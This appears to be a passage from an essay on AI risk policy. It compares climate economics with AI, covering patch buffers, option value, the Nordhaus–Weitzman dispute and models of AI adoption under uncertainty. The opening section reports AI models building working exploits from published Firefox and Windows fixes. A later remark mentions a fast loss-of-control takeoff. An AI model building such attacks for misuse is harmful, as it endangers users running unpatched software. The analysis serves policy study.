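A fix protects only the people who install it. Mozilla normally keeps the details of a flaw private for several months after releasing the fix because some users are slow to update, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). Suppose finding and fixing a flaw takes one month, and the slowest users take another four to install the update. The defence then takes five months, which is fast enough if open models are seven months behind but too slow if they are four months behind. Browsers are also among the easier programs to update, whereas a hospital may have to test an update on its equipment before installing it.

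Releasing a fix can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. This used to take rare expertise. Anthropic gave 18 recent Firefox fixes to Mythos Preview, and the model built working attacks from eight of them without human help. It also built eight complete attacks from 21 fixes for the core of Windows, although Microsoft doesn't publish that code.

Open models can now do some of this too. In a controlled test that Epoch AI published in October 2026, GLM-5.3 attacked six versions of Firefox using fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. For these flaws, the adaptation buffer has already run out, and defenders have only the time between publishing a fix and installing it.

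Open models also help defenders. In July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself against OpenAI's agents. But The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic who points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

The buffer argument is therefore strongest for software that one company can fix and update quickly, and much weaker for defences that depend on new equipment, trained staff or legislation. A law as slow as the EU's AI Act would take several times as long as any of the measured lags. Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short, or the defences too hard to build, to prevent enormous damage, but she still considers preparation a better use of effort than trying to restrict access indefinitely. She limits the argument to misuse by people and is much less confident that adaptation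 would work against a loss of control over AI.

A halt would make slow defences more useful. While development continues, each new capability gives defenders another deadline, perhaps before they have finished preparing for the last one. After a halt, capabilities would stay roughly the same, so even a defence that took ten years to build could still be useful, though it would come too late for anyone harmed in the meantime.

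### No equivalent of the carbon sinks

The ZEC is close to zero because carbon sinks naturally offset the ocean's unfinished warming. In AI, wider access, better tools and more computing power let people do more with existing models, and no natural process removes a capability once people have copied it. People stop using models when better ones replace them, but a halt in development would weaken the incentive to switch, and saved copies would still work.

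Defences can make a copied capability less harmful, but people have to build and maintain them, as with sea walls and unlike carbon sinks. However, they can work much faster than carbon sinks, which take decades to remove much of the carbon left in the air. Once every computer has the fix for a particular flaw, attacks that rely on that flaw stop working, no matter how many people have the model that found it.

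## Deciding before the harm is known: the economics of waiting and learning

A coal plant or an AI system usually goes into service before anyone knows how much harm it will do. People learn some of this later, when it may be too late to act on it. Since the 1970s economists have studied how the prospect of learning more should affect what people do in the meantime. Their answers depend on which choices people can undo, and on whether they can learn about a harm without first risking it.

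### The value of keeping a choice open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that an ordinary comparison of average costs and benefits is incomplete when a choice cannot be undone, because anyone who makes the choice now gives up the chance to use what they would have learned later. Economists call the value of that chance *option value*.

Suppose a town can flood a valley for a reservoir either now or in ten years. The reservoir would be worth £10 million a decade. The valley as it stands is worth £7 million in the first decade, and its value in the second depends on a rare plant that botanists are studying. There is one chance in four that the plant yields a medicine, which would make the valley worth £25 million. Otherwise it will be worth £1 million. The average for the second decade is again £7 million:

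1/4 × 25 + 3/4 × 1 = 7

If the town compares only the averages, it floods the valley at once, because two decades of reservoir are worth £20 million and two decades of valley only £14 million. But it could also wait for the botanists, keep the valley if they find a medicine and flood it if they don't:

7 + 1/4 × 25 + 3/4 × 10 = 20.75

Waiting is better by £0.75 million. It costs the town 10 − 7 = £3 million in the first decade, but the information is worth 1/4 × (25 − 10) = £3.75 million, because in one case out of four it saves the town from losing a £25 million valley for a £10 million reservoir. The calculation uses only averages, so waiting is better even if the town isn't cautious.

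The case for waiting depends on the botanists learning something and on the flood being permanent. If the botanists had nothing to report after ten years, the town would gain nothing by waiting. If it could drain the reservoir and get the valley back unharmed, it should flood the valley now and collect 10 + 13.75 = £23.75 million. The option value can also be too small to justify waiting. With one chance in five of a medicine, the information would be worth exactly the £3 million that waiting costs, and at lower odds it would be worth less.

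### Two things that are hard to undo

The expectation of learning more may favour either stronger or weaker action now, because emissions and investments in cutting them are both hard to undo. This reasoning seems to favour early cuts in emissions, since carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long. But a country that builds wind farms and then learns that warming is harmless can't get its money back. Charles Kolstad in 1996, and Alistair and David Ulph in 1997, examined this complication.

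Two hypothetical countries show how waiting to learn more can be either better or worse than acting now. Each has a one-in-four chance that its climate is sensitive and burning coal does serious damage, and a three-in-four chance that burning coal does no damage. Each will find out which is true after ten years.

The first country can switch to a cleaner fuel for £10 billion a decade and switch back whenever it likes. If the climate is sensitive, the first decade of coal causes £60 billion of permanent damage, and a second decade adds nothing. The second country has to build a clean power plant for £18 billion, and it can't recover that money. If the climate is sensitive, its coal does £40 billion of damage a decade, but the damage stops when the burning stops. The table gives average costs over two decades, in billions of pounds.

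| Plan | Permanent damage, flexible cuts | Temporary damage, sunk investment |
|---|---|---|
| Act from the start and never stop | 20 | 18 |
| Never act | 15 | 20 |
| Act now, stop if the climate is not sensitive | 12.5 | 18 |
| Wait, act only if the climate is sensitive | 17.5 | 14.5 |

If neither country expected to learn anything, only the first two plans would be available. The first country would do nothing and the second would build its plant. The prospect of learning reverses both decisions. The first country should switch fuel at once, which keeps its choice open at an average cost of 10 + 1/4 × 10 = £12.5 billion. Waiting and then switching would cost it 1/4 × (60 + 10) = £17.5 billion, because the switch would come too late to prevent any of the damage. The second country should wait, because there is a three-in-four chance that it will never need the plant. It accepts 1/4 × 40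 = £10 billion of expected damage in the first decade and expects to spend 1/4 × 18 = £4.5 billion on the plant.

Real climate policy contains some of both cases. Past emissions restrict later choices only if people cannot make up for them. If bad news arrives in ten years, a country that still has large emissions can respond by cutting them faster than planned. The restriction becomes serious when even zero emissions would not be low enough, and people would have to remove carbon dioxide from the air faster than they can.

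Waiting also requires investments that are hard to undo. A country that postpones clean power but needs more electricity will probably build coal plants and tie up its money in coal for decades. The case for waiting is therefore strongest where a country can put off building any new power plants.

### Nordhaus and Weitzman on correcting course

The dispute between the economists Martin Weitzman of Harvard and William Nordhaus of Yale was partly about whether people would learn of a climate disaster in time. It began with Weitzman's work on *fat tails*, which are probabilities of extreme events that shrink only slowly as the events get worse. *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2011) compares two probability curves for the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Both give a 50 per cent chance of at least 3 °C and a 15 per cent chance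 of at least 4.5 °C. But the chance of at least 10 °C is 1.4 per cent on the fat-tailed curve and less than one in a million on the thin-tailed one. Existing data could hardly distinguish the two, because nobody has observed such extremes.

Weitzman used this to derive what he called the dismal theorem. If damage grows faster than its probability shrinks, the average loss has no upper limit, and cost-benefit analysis gives no definite answer. He argued that the results of such an analysis can depend on arbitrary assumptions about rare, extreme events, but he didn't claim that people should spend unlimited sums.

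Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. In his simplified version, it holds only if

risk aversion ≥ 1 + k

The parameter k measures how quickly the probability of a collapse in consumption shrinks as the collapse gets deeper, and a low k means a fat tail. He put k at about 3, based on data that included economic disasters in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. For the theorem to hold, risk aversion would then have to be at least 4, which is more than people normally show. He also pointed out that the theorem does not include policies. If nothing can prevent the very worst outcomes, their severity may not be a reason to choose one policy over another.

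Reason's *Wagging the "Fat Tail" of Climate Catastrophe* reports that Nordhaus also contrasted climate change with strangelets, hypothetical particles from physics experiments that might convert the whole Earth into strange matter. In that case, he wrote, there is no point in changing one's mind "in the microsecond after we discover" that the physicists were wrong. Climate change, he argued, gives people time to notice rapid warming, cut emissions and adopt cleaner technology. Chicago Policy Review's *Once In A Centillion Years* describes him as similarly confident in his 2011 article that policy could adapt to new knowledge in time.

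Nordhaus supported this with DICE, his model of the climate and the economy. He defined a catastrophe as a fall in world consumption per person to half its current level or less. According to Reason, the model produced one only if the climate was extremely sensitive, damage rose sharply beyond 3 °C and nobody acted. Even with the physical and damage settings at their extremes, people had 80 years to cut emissions to zero and avoid catastrophe.

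Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, agreed that if carbon dioxide left the air as quickly as sulphur dioxide does, a sensible policy would include waiting to see how bad things were and then changing course. But carbon dioxide leaves slowly, and the ocean also absorbs heat slowly. He called it an open question whether people could learn enough in time, and called reliance on a later correction more "an article of faith" than a conclusion from evidence.

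In 2011 he repeated the argument with new figures. As a rough rule, about 70 per cent of the excess carbon dioxide is still in the air after a century without emissions, and 40 per cent after a thousand years. If the concentration peaked at 800 ppm, against 280 before industry, then

after 100 years: 280 + 0.7 × 520 = 644 ppm

after 1,000 years: 280 + 0.4 × 520 = 488 ppm

These figures support Weitzman's claim that people can't quickly reverse the build-up. However, the zero emissions commitment is close to zero, so little further warming is expected once emissions stop. A late correction can therefore prevent most further surface warming, but it doesn't undo the warming that has already happened. Whether that is good enough depends on the damage at that temperature, and Weitzman was concerned with temperatures at which nobody can estimate the damage.

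He also noticed that a more sensitive climate takes longer to reach any given share of its final warming, which weakens the warning signal. In the two-box model described earlier, if the planet lost heat to space only half as readily, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide would double from 3.3 to 6.6 °C, but the warming in the first decade or so would rise by only about 40 per cent, from 1.9 to 2.7 °C. A dangerous climate is therefore harder to tell from a moderate one in the years when a warning would be most useful.

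Nordhaus's 80 years also leave less time to act than they seem to. Governments took 23 years to get from the climate convention to the Paris Agreement. If people needed 40 years to recognise an extreme climate and agree on a response, half the time would be gone before emissions began to decline. Still, 80 years is long enough for a determined response, and Weitzman had no calculation showing that people would fail. He acknowledged that no cost-benefit study had yet formally included learning over time, and that such a study could in principle settle the dispute.

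Both economists included runaway computer systems in their lists of other possible catastrophes. Nordhaus's distinction matters for AI because people disagree about how much time there would be to respond. A takeoff lasting decades would leave time to correct mistakes, while one lasting minutes would be closer to his example of strangelets.

### A model in which time brings knowledge

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) examines how quickly an economy should adopt a powerful new technology such as AI. In its model, the new technology improves faster than the old one, but it may have disastrous uses, and nobody knows beforehand whether it does. If a disaster strikes, some of the industries already using the new technology will be unable to go back to the old one.

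Suppose society puts the chance that there will be a disaster at μ. If there will be one, it arrives at a rate of λ a year, so each quiet year is evidence that the technology is safe. The belief changes according to

dμ/dt = −λ × μ × (1 − μ)

This is easier to use in terms of odds, the chance of a disaster divided by the chance of none. The odds shrink by a constant proportion each year:

odds after t quiet years = starting odds × e^(−λt)

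In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, μ starts at 20 per cent and λ is 0.05 a year, so a disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, if there is one. The starting odds of a disaster are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. After 20 years without a disaster, the odds fall to 0.25 × e^(−1) = 0.092, so μ is 0.092/1.092 = 8.4 per cent.

A planner who cares about the whole economy should let an industry adopt the technology once

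αN − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)N/(ρ − g_N)]

N and O measure the quality of the new and old technologies. Each part of the condition has a simple meaning:

- αN − O is the extra output the industry gains this year by using the new technology. The factor α measures how well the technology suits that industry.
- μλ is the chance per year, given present beliefs, that a disaster strikes.
- η is the chance that the industry then cannot switch back.
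- O/(ρ − g_O) is the present value of all the output the industry would have had from the old technology. It grows at the rate g_O, and ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future.
- (δ − α)N/(ρ − g_N) is the present value of the damage the industry would go on causing, minus what it would still produce. The damage is δN a year and grows at the rate g_N, like the technology itself.

An industry should adopt the new technology when this year's gain exceeds this year's expected loss from being stuck with it. Early on, the old and new technologies are almost equally good and disaster seems likely, so few industries should adopt. As the new technology's advantage grows and years pass without a disaster, more industries should adopt it, starting with those where it could do the least damage.

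Acemoglu and Lensman's most surprising result is that it can be best to adopt a technology more slowly when it improves faster. In their example, the old technology grows by 2 per cent a year and the new one by either 2.6 or 3.8 per cent. The discount rate is 4 per cent, η is one half and α is 1. The table applies the condition after 30 quiet years to an industry whose damage would be twice its output (δ = 2), with amounts in years of the old technology's output.

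| After 30 quiet years | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Quality compared with the old technology | 1.20 times | 1.72 times |
| Gain this year from using it | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| Belief in a disaster | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| Loss if the industry is trapped | 136 | 908 |
| Expected loss this year | 0.18 | 1.20 |
| Adopt now? | Yes | No |

Faster growth makes the yearly gain 3.6 times as large but the loss from being trapped 6.7 times as large. The reason is the divisor ρ − g_N, which is 0.014 in the slower case and 0.002 in the faster one. When damage grows almost as fast as society discounts it, damage in the distant future counts for nearly as much as damage today, so the total is very large. The same is true of the benefits, and because most of them lie far in the future, a few years' delay loses little of the total. This industry should adopt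 after about 29 years with the slower technology and about 37 with the faster one. Full adoption across the economy takes about 40 years in the slower case and almost 60 in the faster one.

The result reverses if the damage is smaller than the technology's output. Even a trapped industry then gains something, and faster growth favours earlier adoption. Even with large damage, faster growth can speed up adoption for a time, because the new technology overtakes the old one sooner. The argument for slowing down a fast technology therefore depends on its harms growing with its abilities and eventually exceeding its benefits. This is plausible for hacking, which does more damage as models improve, but less obvious for harms such as bad medical advice, which better models might give less often.

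Companies would adopt the technology too early even if they shared the planner's beliefs, because they don't pay for all the damage. In one of Acemoglu and Lensman's examples, a company bears only the square root of the damage its industry does to society. If that damage is 2, the company acts as if it were 1.41, and in the fast-growth case it adopts after about 26 years instead of 37. A tax equal to the expected damage that the company ignores would correct this. If regulators cannot set a different tax for each industry, they can still help by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous industries until it has a longer record of safety.

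These adoption dates depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. Acemoglu and Lensman set the starting belief at 20 per cent by doubling a survey's median estimate of existential risk, to allow for lesser disasters, and they assumed the average wait of 20 years. They also left out risk aversion. Most importantly, their model assumes that society learns at the same speed whether one industry uses the technology or all of them do. They defended this simplification by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread, but acknowledged that early use might help people learn.

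### When people learn only by use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changed that assumption. In his model there are two periods, and society chooses what share x of the possible uses of AI to allow in the first. If AI is harmful, the harm comes to light with probability x. Wide use therefore reveals more than limited use, and no use reveals nothing. If the first period passes quietly, the belief in harm falls from μ to

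μ(1 − x)/[μ(1 − x) + 1 − μ]

With a starting belief of 27 per cent and half of all uses allowed, a quiet first period lowers the belief to 0.135/(0.135 + 0.73) = 15.6 per cent.

Gans expresses Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption in the same formula by replacing x with a fixed number. The chance of finding a harm then doesn't depend on how many people use the technology, as if the learning took place in a laboratory. This change accounts for most of the disagreement, because people can safely wait to learn about harms if knowledge comes with time alone, but they learn nothing by waiting if it comes only from use.

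To see how much difference this makes, suppose full use of AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period and, if AI is harmful, damage of 4. Without learning, society should allow AI only if the chance of harm is below 25 per cent. The table compares an optimistic society, which puts that chance at 20 per cent, with a pessimistic one, which puts it at 27 per cent. It ignores discounting and assumes the laboratory has a 50 per cent chance of finding a harm. The shares are calculated directly from the gains and losses in Gans's model because two formulas in the 2024 manuscript contain algebraic errors.

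| How society learns | Can it reverse adoption? | Best first-period use at 20% | Best first-period use at 27% |
|---|---|---|---|
| It doesn't | Yes or no | 100% | 0% |
| In the laboratory | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| In the laboratory | No | 0% | 0% |
| By use | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| By use | No | 67% | 45% |

The pessimists' decision changes most. If they allow full use for one period, their expected payoff in that period is 1 − 0.27 × 4 = −0.08. But they then learn whether AI is harmful, and in the 73 per cent of cases where it isn't, they gain 1 in the second period. Their expected total is −0.08 + 0.73 = 0.65, so the trial is well worth running if they can stop afterwards. If adoption is permanent, they would expect to lose 0.08 in each period from full use, and the best they can do is a partial trial of 45 per cent.

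For the optimists, learning by use matters only when adoption is permanent. They would allow every use if they expected to learn nothing, but the chance of learning more makes it sensible to hold back a third of the uses. Laboratory learning makes them more cautious still, because they can learn without allowing any use.

Neither assumption fits every kind of harm. Gans accepts that laboratories work well for medicines, buildings and other physical products, which behave much the same in a test as in use. Human reactions are harder to test. His example is schools. Generative AI could discourage pupils at first by making assessment harder, but later give them new and more personal ways to learn, so a short trial might find only the first effect.

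The GPT-4o update fits Gans's argument well, because wide use quickly exposed a fault that tests and a small trial had missed. The update was also reversible, and his argument is strongest when that is true. The Medicare breach fits less well, because nobody learned anything from it for up to 54 days.

Gans's argument also assumes that the chance of finding a harm rises in proportion to use. Common software faults often appear much sooner than this implies. If 1 per cent of 500 million users had one conversation a week with a new model, a fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would appear about 50 times a week. Releasing the model to the other 99 per cent would then add little knowledge but expose many more people to the fault. Wide use provides more information when a harm arises only at scale, as in the flash crash.

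People can improve their options by preparing for harm in advance. Gans suggests investing in computer security, support for people who lose their jobs, and records that nobody can falsify later. These investments can make learning by use less valuable, because people gain less from discovering a harm they have already made milder. He also wants governments to fund several AI designs, including some that are not commercially successful. If the leading design proves harmful, people will need a workable alternative. Without one, they may be unable to stop using the harmful one.

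### Harm that nobody can see yet

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, everyone knows about a disaster as soon as it strikes. In Gans's, using the technology can reveal a harm by the end of the first period. But some harms go on for years before anyone notices, so the following calculation, devised for this comparison, adds a detection lag to Acemoglu and Lensman's belief equation.

Suppose again that people start with a belief of 20 per cent, but that a harm, if there is one, begins at a rate of 0.2 a year, or after five years on average. If everyone would notice it immediately, five quiet years change the odds to

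0.25 × e^(−0.2 × 5) = 0.092

The belief in disaster falls to 0.092/1.092 = 8.4 per cent. This is the same as in Acemoglu and Lensman's example, but the fall takes five years instead of 20 because the assumed rate is four times as high.

Now suppose the harm becomes visible only four years after it begins. Five quiet years then show only that no harm began in the first year. Anything that began later would still be hidden. The odds are therefore

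0.25 × e^(−0.2 × 1) = 0.205

The belief is 0.205/1.205 = 17.0 per cent, about twice as high as before. Five years without bad news have lowered it by only three percentage points.

Part of this 17.0 per cent is the chance that the harm has already begun. At the outset, the chance that a harm would begin between the end of year one and the end of year five was

0.2 × (e^(−0.2) − e^(−1)) = 0.2 × (0.819 − 0.368) = 0.090

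The chance of seeing nothing for five years was 0.8 for a safe technology, plus 0.2 × 0.819 = 0.164 for a harmful one whose harm had not begun in the first year. That makes 0.964. The chance that harm is already under way, given that nobody has seen any, is therefore

0.090/0.964 = 9.4 per cent

The remaining 7.6 percentage points are the chance that harm will begin later. The table shows how the belief develops if the quiet continues.

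| Quiet years | Belief if harm is visible at once | Belief if harm is hidden for four years | Of which already under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 0 |
| 4 | 10.1% | 20.0% | 11.0 points |
| 5 | 8.4% | 17.0% | 9.4 points |
| 9 | 4.0% | 8.4% | 4.6 points |

For the first four years, people learn nothing at all. After that they learn at the normal speed but remain four years behind, so they need nine quiet years to reach the confidence they would otherwise have had after five. From the fourth year on, harm already under way makes up a constant share of the belief:

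share already under way = 1 − e^(−0.2 × 4) = 55 per cent

The danger also grows during the hidden years if more people adopt the technology. If use doubles every year, then between the start of the harm and its discovery exposure grows by a factor of

2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16

If use of a system doubled every year, a harm that began when it had one million users and took four years to detect would come to light when it had 16 million. Total exposure over those four years would be about 21.6 million person-years, compared with 4 million if use had stayed level.

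A hidden harm weakens the case for early adoption in both models. Using 17.0 per cent instead of 8.4 in Acemoglu and Lensman's condition doubles the expected loss from being trapped, and any damage already being done adds to that loss. In Gans's model, the benefit of learning by use depends on people getting the news while they can still act on it. If they get it four years later, use may have spread to industries that cannot go back.

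The size of the effect depends on how long the harm stays hidden. With a detection lag of 54 days, the longest possible for the Medicare breach, only about 3 per cent of the remaining belief in harm would be that it is already under way. If monitoring shortened a four-year lag to one year, the belief in harm after five quiet years would be 10.1 per cent instead of 17.0, and the part of it that concerns harm already under way would be 1.8 points instead of 9.4. Exposure would double before discovery instead of growing 16-fold.

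If use is the only way to learn, a long detection lag is a reason to start a small trial early and keep it small until the hidden period has passed, rather than to avoid use altogether. An early start matters because the four years begin with the first use. A hospital could, for example, compare doctors who work with AI with doctors who don't for several years before relying on it everywhere.

Such a trial is harder to arrange for AI than for most technologies because AI companies replace their models within months. A four-year trial of one model would probably end long after most people had stopped using it, and newer models may have faults that the old one lacked. In climate science, old evidence still applies because carbon dioxide emitted today is chemically the same as carbon dioxide emitted a century ago.
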